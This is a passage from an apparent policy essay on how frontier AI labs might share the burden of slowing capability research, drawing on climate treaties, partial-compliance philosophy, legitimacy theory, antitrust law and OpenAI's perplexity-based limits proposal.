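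Another percentage rule limits research to a fraction of each company's own compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the example of a company that reduces capability research from 66 percent of its compute to 20 percent. If every company had to meet the 20 percent limit, one that already used most of its compute to serve customers would have little to cut. Zuckerberg says Meta has committed to using its compute that way, so Meta might have to cut less research than its rivals.

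Equal cost sounds fairer than either, but it depends on how much each lab loses per unit cut. The table assumes that C loses twice as much per unit as A or B, perhaps because it has no other business. Cuts of 12, 12 and 6 then cost all three the same. The rule favours whichever lab can least spare its compute, whether it leads or follows, and gives every lab a reason to exaggerate its losses.

Dividing the cut by ability to bear it can put the largest share on a small lab. Suppose C is the small AI division of a conglomerate with four times the wealth of either rival. This is plausible, since Google and Meta can pay for AI research out of advertising and Anthropic cannot. If the labs divide the cut according to wealth, C gives up all 20 of its units. This absurd result comes from making the richest company do the cutting when it could pay instead. A could make most of the cut while C covered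 part of A's losses.

Dividing the burden by contribution to the risk usually puts more of it on the leader. If the danger from a lab grows with the square of its research compute, the three labs contribute in the ratio 25 to 9 to 4, and their cuts come to about 20, 7 and 3. Amodei has conceded that being ahead speeds up the whole field, which is another reason for the leader to do more. But a follower with poor safeguards may add more danger than its compute suggests, and a leader would want the rule to account for that.

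A single ceiling is hardest on the leader. Capping everyone at 25 units takes 25 from A, 5 from B and nothing from C, which erases A's lead over B. OpenAI's idea of common limits would cap capability instead of compute, but it would also stop the front-runner first. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the proposed measure, pretraining loss, does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. If labs used that measure alone, the ceiling would favour whichever lab was best at the second stage, wherever it ranked overall.

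None of these rules is so clearly right that a lab must be acting in bad faith if it prefers another. But a developer that switched rules, arguing for a ceiling while it was behind and for proportional cuts once it had taken the lead, would look as if it cared mainly about its competitive position.

### What an unfair share excuses

Under the six rules, A would give up between 5 and 25 units, B between 5 and 12, and C between 0 and 20. A can reasonably object to a cut of 15 and offer 5, but it cannot justify cutting nothing, because every rule in the table requires it to cut something. Only C can cite one of the rules to justify refusing any cut. That rule is the ceiling, which would bind C as soon as it reached 25 units.

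Climate researchers judge countries in a similar way. IGSD (2023), an environmental policy institute, describes how the Climate Action Tracker calculates a "fair share range" for 42 countries. The tracker draws on more than 40 studies and gives equal weight to seven ideas of fairness. A country can dispute where in its range it belongs, but a country outside its range has a much weaker defence. Stemplowska (2019), in *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share*, makes the same point about countries that turn refugees away. Even if nobody knows a country's exact share, some countries clearly do less than any reasonable account would require.

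A developer with a real grievance should therefore make the smallest cut that it can defend and argue about the rest.

### Unequal shares in the ozone and climate treaties

Governments have openly agreed on unequal shares before. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then used in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person each year had ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the parties created a fund through which richer countries paid the extra cost of switching to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after holding out for such help. Industrialised countries had to stop using CFCs, with a few exceptions, by 1996, and developing countries by 2010. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

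The grace period depended on a number that anyone could check, and it ended, unlike the privileges of the five nuclear-weapon states. The parties also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, so those countries could not easily supply everyone else.

A pact among AI developers could copy much of this. C might carry on at 20 units for a fixed period and then make the same percentage cut as its rivals, while A and B shared their safety tools with it. The period would have to be much shorter, though, because a lab ten months behind could cause a disaster on its own, whereas a small country that went on using CFCs for ten years did little damage.

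The climate treaties had more trouble dividing the burden. In the 1992 Framework Convention on Climate Change, governments agreed to act according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", a phrase that combines contribution to the problem with ability to bear the cost. Under the Kyoto Protocol, only industrialised countries had binding targets. A few months before the protocol was concluded, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound the United States without also setting commitments for developing countries over the same period. President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, partly because it exempted China and India.

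The objection had some force. China became the largest emitter of carbon dioxide in about 2006, and the protocol did not automatically increase a country's duties as its emissions grew. But in 2001 the average American still emitted several times as much as the average Chinese citizen, and the United States was far richer. The United States therefore owed a substantial cut under both halves of the 1992 phrase, whatever China owed. The Paris Agreement of 2015 brought in nearly every country, but it did so by letting each one decide how much to promise in its required pledge.

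The Montreal Protocol is the better model for developers because its exception had a clear test and an end date. But CFCs were easier to give up than research compute is, because chemical companies could develop substitutes and labs have no comparable replacement.

### After A refuses

Suppose the labs agree to proportional cuts of 15, 9 and 6, and A then refuses to cut. B and C have three obvious choices.

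| What B and C do | A keeps | B keeps | C keeps | Total cut | A's share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to their own shares | 50 | 21 | 14 | 15 | 59% |
| Make up the shortfall | 50 | 12 | 8 | 30 | 71% |
| Match A | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 50% |

Someone who thinks the labs owe restraint only to each other would recommend matching A. If the labs also owe it to the public, B and C must choose between the other two options. Philosophers call this a problem of partial compliance, and call the extra work left by people who don't do their part "slack".

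The philosopher Liam Murphy argued in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that nobody has to do more because others do less than their share. He thinks that a duty to help belongs collectively to everyone who can help, and that each person owes only what they would owe if all the others did their part. Kugelberg and Stemplowska, in *Partial Compliance Theory*, explain the view with ten adults beside a pond in which ten children are drowning. If nine adults walk away, the tenth still owes only one rescue. Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, reads Murphy as applying the view even to drowning children, while Kugelberg and Stemplowska write that he may allow exceptions for special emergencies.

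David Miller reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. In *Taking up the slack?* (2013, first published 2011), he asks what countries should do when they have kept a fishing quota or a climate target and others have not. He thinks the adults who leave the pond, unlike a fallen tree blocking the way to it, can still be held to account, and their responsibility does not pass to those who stayed. According to Owen (2018), in *‘Taking up the Slack’ in the Context of Refugee Protection*, Miller accepts a humanitarian duty to do more if the extra burden is reasonable, but thinks nobody may enforce it. On this view, a government could make B and C cut 9 and 6 units, but could only ask them for the rest.

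Stemplowska replies that people's duties do change with what others do. If one adult quickly saves all ten children, the other nine no longer have to save anybody. Similarly, if one lab found a cheap way to make every model safe, its rivals could stop holding back. It would be odd if other people's actions could reduce a person's duty but never increase it.

Anja Karnein argued in 2014 that what people owe to those in need is separate from what they owe to others who share the duty. A treats B and C unfairly, but that dispute does not involve the people whom an accident would kill. Owen adds that if B and C stop at their fair shares, they shift the burden of A's refusal from the group that owes the duty to the people it is meant to protect. He also thinks that people who could have set up a way to enforce a shared duty, and chose not to, are partly responsible for the shortfall. Labs that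 opposed outside enforcement of a limit would therefore struggle to argue that A's refusal is none of their concern.

Stemplowska defends a duty to take up the slack only where people are in dire need and the burden is reasonable. She doubts that a lecturer must mark a colleague's share of the exams, or that a parent must do another's share of the tidying after a school event. The duty more plausibly applies to a danger of mass death, at least for developers who believe in the danger.

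### How much more B and C should do

When others make up the shortfall, A gains much more than the adults who walk away from the pond, who save only their own time. If B and C double their cuts, A's share of the remaining research compute rises from 59 to 71 percent, and A is the lab that has shown the least willingness to hold back.

Horton's account of fairness handles this better than Murphy's. Murphy denied that a principle is unfair in the usual sense if it asks the same of everyone. Horton compares this with a prison warden who promises extra rations for a month's work, then demands a second month and defends this by saying he treats every prisoner that way. Horton concludes that asking people to do more than their share is unfair, but that the objection grows with the extra burden and is sometimes outweighed. If A fell short by one unit, B and C could cover it with 0.6 and 0.4, and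 refusing would be petty. Going from a 30 percent cut to 60 percent is a serious sacrifice, and they could reasonably stop somewhere in between.

They should also ask whether a deeper cut would work. Kugelberg and Stemplowska set aside cases where those who comply can't affect the outcome, such as a rescue that needs all ten adults. If the danger depends only on the most capable lab, B and C can't affect it, because A still has its 50 units whatever they do. If every unit adds to the danger, their extra 15 units of cuts reduce it as much as A's cuts would have.

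Even when deeper cuts would achieve little, B and C may be able to help in other ways. *Stepping in for the Polluters?*, an article on climate justice, accepts that it is unfair when some countries have to step in for others, but denies that this settles whether they should. It adds that if further emission cuts proved ineffective, countries could take up the slack in another way. B and C could, for example, spend the money on research into monitoring and publish the results for A to use.

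Murphy's limit covers only duties to help. He accepts that each person has an individual duty not to harm others, so B cannot use A's refusal to excuse a dangerous model of its own. Other people's conduct can also make a harmless act harmful. Stemplowska points out that you may normally pass a thirsty person a glass of water, but not after you have seen someone put poison in it. If 70 units is the most the world can safely bear, some of B's research may be harmless only if A cuts back.

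### What the refuser owes afterwards

Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, agrees that people should take up at least some slack, and blames the unfairness on those who leave it. Someone who walks away from the pond wrongs both the children and the rescuers who have to do more. Finley calls the wrong to the rescuers "burden dumping".

When two parties refuse, each can try to blame the other. In Finley's example, six children are drowning and three swimmers can each save up to three. One swimmer saves three while Smith and Jones do nothing. Jones argues that refusing did not add to the swimmer's burden, because with Smith staying out, Jones and the swimmer would have had to save three each anyway. Finley still holds Jones partly responsible, because Jones was not even willing to help.

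If a poisoned man instead needs two ingredients for an antidote, and Jones offers one while Smith withholds the other, Jones is not to blame for the death. A lab that sincerely offers to hold back if its rivals do is in a similar position, provided that its own restraint would achieve nothing without theirs. A lab that only points out that another lab has refused resembles Jones in the earlier case, where he is to blame.

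A refuser that has shifted its burden onto others may owe them compensation. A avoided a cut of 15 units, and B and C made up for it by cutting 9 and 6 units beyond their own shares, so the size of any debt is clear. A could repay it in kind by cutting 30 units the following year while B and C cut none. The total would again be 70, and over the two years the labs would average 35, 21 and 14 units, as the proportional rule required.

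A year's lead might have won A customers and researchers that it would keep, and a catastrophe in the meantime would leave nobody to compensate. Money might cover the lost customers, but B and C would need a government to make A pay, particularly if A never signed anything. Their claim is also weaker if A had reasonable doubts about the danger, since Finley blames only those who had a fair chance to see what was right and do it. *A Changing Moral Climate*, which argues that countries should make up for others' missing emission cuts, adds that fairness should be restored in the long run. Restoring it is easier if the parties record everyone's share at the start, including the share of any party that refuses, because they can then see who did another party's share.

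A refuser that makes an exempting demand may owe more. Stemplowska imagines a state, Slacker, that could take in refugees but instead forces them on another state, Fair, which has already done its part. She thinks Fair must not resist, because the refugees need protection and Slacker won't provide it. But Fair has two claims to compensation, one for doing Slacker's work and one for being forced to do it. She compares Fair to a car owner who could stop a thief only by shooting a bystander in the leg. The owner has to let the car go, but the thief has still wronged the owner. If A refuses its own cut and successfully lobbies for a law that makes B cut 18 units and C cut 12, B and C should obey the law for the public's sake, and A owes them for the extra 15 units and for the compulsion.

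## Who may set the limit and what they may demand

A lab may have to obey a law even if it is unfair, but it does not have to obey an unfair rule written by its competitors. The difference is legitimacy, the right of a body or agreement to set rules for others and expect them to comply. A developer that never agreed to a limit can reasonably ask what gives others the right to impose it.

If lab C's next model could kill people, C has a reason to hold back regardless of who tells it to. But the danger doesn't determine whether C should wait 60 days or 90 before using a new model to build the next one. Somebody has to choose a number for all the labs, and C needs a reason to follow that choice even if it would have chosen differently. Drivers have such a reason to obey a speed limit they think is slightly too low.

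In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that one party has authority over another if the second would more reliably do what it already has reason to do by following the first's instructions than by trusting its own judgment. A developer that profits from doubting the danger might well do better to defer to an independent body that had seen its test results. It is less clear that the developer should defer to labs A and B, which profit when it slows down.

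### Two standards of legitimacy

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, asked what entitles bodies such as the World Trade Organization to make rules. They wanted a standard less demanding than full justice, because people who disagree about justice still need institutions. They did not think the consent of states was enough, since weak states often have little choice about joining and many governments do not represent their people. Their standard has several parts:

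- Democratic states continue to consent to the institution.
- It does not violate basic human rights.
- It provides benefits that no feasible alternative would provide as well.
- Its conduct matches its own stated procedures and goals.
- It gives outsiders enough reliable information to check all this, and lets them challenge its aims and the terms on which it answers for itself.

Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, political theorists at Stockholm University, put more weight on democracy. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), they argue that discussions of AI governance concentrate on good outcomes and neglect who makes the decisions. They hold that legitimacy requires a democratic minimum, meaning that the people who live under the rules have a chance to help shape them as equals. An expert agency can still make decisions if a democratic process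 has delegated that power to it. They conclude that much of today's global AI governance falls short of this standard.

Both works are about political institutions, so applying them to a contract among companies stretches them a little. They differ on a private pact that prevented a disaster when no government would act. Under Buchanan and Keohane's standard, preventing the disaster would count somewhat in the pact's favor. Erman and Furendal could welcome the result but would still deny that the companies had a right to rule anyone.

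### Rivals, presidents and legislatures

If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to a 60-day wait, their promises would bind the three of them. Meta might owe them something under the principle of fair play, but only because it benefited from their sacrifice. They would have no authority over Meta, and no democratic state would have consented to the rule. The three could improve their position by publishing the terms and letting outsiders audit them, although the industry's patchy record with earlier pledges would count against them on integrity.

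A government-brokered pact has a somewhat better claim to set the limit. An elected president backed the White House Accord, but Congress did not vote on it, and one of the signatories reportedly drafted it. The European code of practice has a stronger democratic basis. Its drafters heard from hundreds of companies, academics and civil society groups, and it rests on duties that elected legislators had already enacted. Neither document can bind a developer that does not sign it, though the European legislation behind the code can.

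A statute binds a developer whether or not it agrees. Voters can replace the legislators who passed it, and courts can strike it down if it exceeds their powers. On either standard, a statute is the best way for a country to limit its own developers. But it leaves out everyone abroad. An accident at an American lab could kill people in Brazil, who can't vote for Congress, and only a treaty or similar arrangement would give their government a say.

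Congress may also be unable to enact a law for now. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that members of the new Congress want to regulate AI heavily, but the president prefers light regulation and could veto any bill. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Buchanan and Keohane's test of benefit compares an institution only with realistic alternatives, so a voluntary pact looks better by that test if no law is feasible. Companies that lobbied against the law could not fairly use this argument.

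### The charge that pacing protects the leaders

The main objection to a private pact is that the leading companies would use it to keep their lead. In Global Times, Zhang Xiaorong, director of a Beijing technology research institute, calls the proposed slowdown a move by front-runners to "convert short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian of Fudan University adds that established companies can absorb the cost of testing and audits, while later entrants struggle to do so. Another Chinese researcher says the Americans have turned safety into a geopolitical tool.

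Liu's point can be illustrated with an example. If testing, audits and resident evaluators cost $20 million a year, they take 0.2 percent of revenue from a company that earns $10 billion and 40 percent from one that earns $50 million. A rule can avoid this by exempting small companies, as many of the rules Anthropic favours do, or by charging for evaluation in proportion to revenue. A waiting period is less of a problem because it doesn't burden a company that has no new frontier model to delay.

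The geopolitical charge is less consistent. The same article boasts that Chinese models account for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, more than the American share. If Chinese developers are gaining so quickly, an American slowdown would help them. The charge makes more sense against Amodei's whole programme. He wants to keep chips from China while American companies slow down, which would subject Chinese developers to restrictions they had no part in making.

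On 18 September, four American consumers made a similar accusation in an antitrust complaint filed in San Francisco. They allege that the push for pacing is a self-interested agreement among competitors to restrain the improvement of their products, according to Constantin (2026) in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*. The Associated Press identified the defendants as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Constantin points out that Zuckerberg had declined to coordinate that week for reasons similar to the plaintiffs', namely that competition and liability already make labs careful.

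Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, told CNBC on the day of the filing that he considered the industry's change of mind responsible and not self-interested. Nobody seems to have asked him about the lawsuit, in which Microsoft is not a defendant. He also said that everything of value had gone through standards bodies that involve industry, the public and Congress. His point about standards bodies is a better reply than his assurance about motives, because it is harder for the leading companies to shape a rule to their own advantage when outsiders help write it.

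A company can sincerely fear a catastrophe and also hope to keep its lead, so its motives will not show whether a pact is a cartel. The terms are better evidence. A pact is less likely to be a cartel if it restricts the leader at least as much as its followers, admits newcomers on the same terms, shares its safety findings with outsiders and expires unless someone renews it. Even such a pact has drawbacks for people who had no part in negotiating it. Slower progress might delay a medicine as well as a disaster, and no lab is obliged to represent the four plaintiffs' interest in better products.

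### What competition law is likely to allow

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so it does not cover Anthropic's training delay or OpenAI's pauses if each company decided alone. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts suggesting an actual agreement, not only that rivals acted alike. Executives' public praise for one another's essays may not amount to an agreement, and they have no common speed limit in operation, so the consumers' case will be harder to prove.

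Labs that did want to act together could do so in several ways. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists seven, ranging from testing one another's models to a joint pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. He identifies four main antitrust concerns: limits on output, price fixing, dividing up markets and sharing commercially sensitive information. General antitrust principles suggest roughly this ranking:

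| What labs do together | Main concern | Likely treatment in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Test one another's models, report incidents, share safety methods | Commercial plans may leak | Usually lawful if they keep to safety |
| Develop open technical standards | The standard may shut out a competitor | Usually lawful if the process is open |
| Pool computing power or build test models jointly | Cooperation may spread to products | Courts weigh benefits against harm to competition |
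| Pause training or limit its speed | Output and innovation fall | Serious legal risk without government backing |
| Divide customers or fix prices to recover the cost | Competition ends | Illegal |

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) suggests that a court would not accept safety as a justification for labs agreeing to pause. In that case, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that this was an argument for Congress, and that a court could not excuse an agreement because competition itself was harmful. AI companies that say competition forces them to be reckless are making much the same argument.

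Judges also have reason to worry about agreements to slow research. In 1969 the US government accused the main American carmakers of conspiring to hold back devices that reduce pollution, and the companies settled. European authorities have sometimes been more lenient. In 1999 the European Commission let washing machine manufacturers agree to stop making the least efficient models, because the savings for buyers and the benefits to the environment outweighed the loss of choice.

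Companies have much more freedom when they ask for a law. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), American courts have generally protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims, even when the lobbyists want to hurt a competitor. If Congress then required a 60-day wait, the labs would not need an agreement among themselves.

Amodei accepts that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter labs from useful work, and suggests clearer guidance and safe harbours modelled on existing laws for joint research and information sharing. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had joint guidelines for collaboration between competitors until 2024.

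Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and think that safety talks can proceed without one. They are probably right about shared tests and incident reports, but a joint limit on training is riskier. If Congress granted an exemption for such a limit, it could require a public agency to approve the terms, hear objections and withdraw its approval if the labs began to coordinate on prices or customers.

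Competition law gives a developer one good excuse for refusing to join an agreement, because staying out of an agreement that would be illegal is not unfair to rivals. But Meta could not use that excuse to decline joint safety testing or to oppose a statute that would remove the legal risk.

### A law from Congress or a common score

Amodei and OpenAI would give the decision to different people. Amodei wants Congress to set the rules, an agency to adjust the waiting period and embedded evaluators to report what happens inside the labs. Under an earlier draft bill from Anthropic, the Commerce Department would rely on an independent evaluator's assessment to ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Anthropic gave the draft to a few congressional offices, and someone leaked it to the press in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand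 Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, on the draft.

The judge would make the final decision, but most of the judge's information would probably come from the evaluator. Mowshowitz objects that the lab would choose this evaluator itself. He also thinks the draft requires too much proof before a court can act and overrides too much state law. Cimino replied that Anthropic would revise the language on state law and was open to discussing the rest. The draft did not include pacing. Cimino said the idea was so new that the company had not yet settled how to put it into law.

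OpenAI starts with a measurement. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity. A language model reads a text piece by piece and gives each possible next piece a probability. If it gave the pieces that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the logarithm of its perplexity is

−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

A perfect predictor would score 0, and a model that always gave the right piece a probability of one half would score about 0.69. OpenAI published its own figures for the first time. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and the company's latest models score below 0.8. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to emerge at scores between roughly 0.70 and 0.68. He wants developers to commit to not crossing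 common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

The way labs calculate a shared limit can favour one of them. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the logarithms of the probabilities they assign to its pieces add up to −800 for both. If the score is this total divided by the number of pieces, with the minus sign dropped, a model that splits the passage into 1,000 pieces scores 0.8 and one that splits it into 1,250 scores 0.64. A limit that rules out scores below 0.7 would stop only the second. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this problem, but the labs would still have to agree on a test passage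 that none of them had trained on.

The score also misses whatever a model learns after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, though they were released almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed it, although it might have caught GPT-4.5, a larger model released in between. Mowshowitz and Ajeya Cotra of METR still welcome the measure, and Cotra calls it a natural one to track and to create limits around. It is probably most useful for comparing successive models from the same lab.

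Even with a perfect score, someone would still have to decide how much danger is acceptable. In its November statement, OpenAI wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, as Constantin notes. But in Pachocki's essay, the developers set the norms. Altman has linked the idea to the White House Accord, whose signatories agreed to set standards together. Unless a government takes over, the companies would choose the limit, decide when they had reached the milestone and check one another's safety claims.

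OpenAI does not mean to exclude governments. Altman urged the UN Security Council in September to have countries adopt shared standards, and in *our principles* OpenAI expects periods when it must work with governments and international agencies before it goes further. The two plans could fit together, since Congress could write a score into a statute or let an agency set one. Until that happens, OpenAI's plan is quicker to start and more open about capabilities, while Amodei's would give a developer that refused the limit a reason to obey that did not come from its competitors.

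### From reasons to penalties

Most disputes about a refuser concern something less than full obedience. A rival might only want an explanation, or a look at some test results. The more a demand would restrict the refuser, the better the claim its author needs:

| Demand | Co-signatories | Restrained rivals | A refusing rival | The public | A government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for refusing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
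| Disclosure | As the pact provides | Safety information, if they share theirs | Safety information, if it shares its own | Information about risks to them | By law |
| Outside verification | As the pact provides | As a condition of cooperating | As a condition of cooperating | Through lawmakers | By law |
| Compliance | Yes | As a matter of fairness, without force | No | Basic safeguards at once, and exact limits through lawmakers | By law |
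| Penalties | Those in the pact | No, but each may withdraw its own help | No | Compensation in court for harm | By law, with a hearing |

Anyone whom a model could harm may ask why its developer will not accept a limit. This includes a rival that also refuses, because answering takes little effort and the rival's staff face the same danger. The answer should be specific enough for others to check. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a laboratory's public account of its controls name the person who owns the decision and include a date, a number others can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested. Zuckerberg's explanation of Meta's refusal had a name and, in the Muse delay, a stop the company had used, but no number others could measure. In return, the refuser may ask for the evidence behind the limit and the reason its rivals chose 60 days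 instead of 30.

Disclosure goes further, since a developer has to reveal facts it might prefer to keep private. The public has the strongest claim to information about the dangers it bears, including incidents and safety test results. Rivals can ask for the same information if they publish their own, but they have no right to one another's product plans. Rosenbacke and colleagues think a lab could start alone by publishing who can stop a project and how much time it spends building models compared with checking them. Neither disclosure reveals what its models can do. Pachocki revealed more when he published OpenAI's scores, which he admitted gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. A refuser may insist that everyone disclose the same things and that trade secrets go only to a neutral body.

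With outside verification, others no longer have to take the developer's word. Co-signatories can insist on it if their pact provides for it. Rivals without a pact can make it a condition of sharing their safety tools, but only a government can compel a developer to let inspectors in. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answers that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. That is largely true, though an evaluator who can publish findings still gives customers, investors and lawmakers information they can act on.

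A refuser can reasonably reject an evaluator with close ties to its competitor. Rosenbacke and colleagues would require outside checkers to be neither paid by the organisation they check nor answerable to it. A public agency could achieve this by assigning evaluators and paying them from a levy on all frontier developers. The refuser could also demand that evaluators get the same access everywhere. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy a class of missiles, each let the other's inspectors onto its sites.

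A demand for compliance needs still more justification. Co-signatories can demand what a developer promised. Rivals already keeping a fair limit can tell a developer that benefits from their restraint that it owes its share, but fairness does not let them force it to comply. A rival that refuses the limit can't claim that anyone owes it compliance, although it may ask for a law that binds everyone. Members of the public may already insist that a developer not expose them to grave danger, but they cannot each choose how many days it must wait, so they need lawmakers to decide that.

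The refuser may demand in return that the limit apply equally to all developers. Their duties may still differ, because a rule can set a threshold that a small developer has not yet reached, but like cases must be treated alike. If Meta has to wait 60 days before using a new model for research, so does Anthropic. The refuser may also ask for a date on which the limit expires or comes up for review, since the danger may turn out to be smaller or larger than people feared.

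Penalties require the clearest authority. Signatories can agree in advance on fines or on the loss of shared tools. Rivals outside a pact may individually decline to help a developer that refuses the limit, but if they all agreed to cut it off from chips or customers, they could face an antitrust claim for a group boycott. Any other punishment is up to governments and courts. Stock exchanges, which Rosenbacke and colleagues mention, are a useful model because they decide beforehand how far prices must fall before trading stops. A developer that knows the threshold and the penalty in advance cannot say that officials invented them to punish it.

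A developer may also demand a hearing and an appeal to someone who does not compete with it. An emergency makes this harder. Cimino wants courts to act quickly but apply a meaningful standard of proof, while Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. Suppose that halting a safe model for two weeks would cost $1 billion and leaving a dangerous one running would cause $100 billion in damage. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, halting it has the lower expected cost when 100*p* exceeds 1 − *p*, or once *p* passes about 1 percent. On these figures, a judge who waited until danger was more likely than not would act far too late.

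But a 1 percent standard would let officials halt almost any frontier model, including one whose maker had offended the president. A reasonable compromise would let the government issue a brief emergency order on slight evidence, but the order would lapse unless the government proved a stronger case at a prompt hearing. The government might also have to compensate a developer whose model it had stopped in bad faith.

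A developer that refuses a rule should also have a say in making it. Its rivals should publish a draft, invite objections and answer them before they expect anyone else to comply. Microsoft did something similar in September, when it opened a draft code of conduct for its own models to six weeks of public comment. The refuser should not have a veto, however, because a developer that could block every rule it disliked would be setting the limit for everybody.

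Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and, as a signatory of the White House Accord, can attend the meetings that are supposed to set standards. If it stays away from those meetings, it cannot fairly object later that its rivals wrote the rules without it. Mistral and Z.ai have neither of these ways to be heard, so they would have a stronger complaint about any standard that the American companies wrote and expected them to follow.
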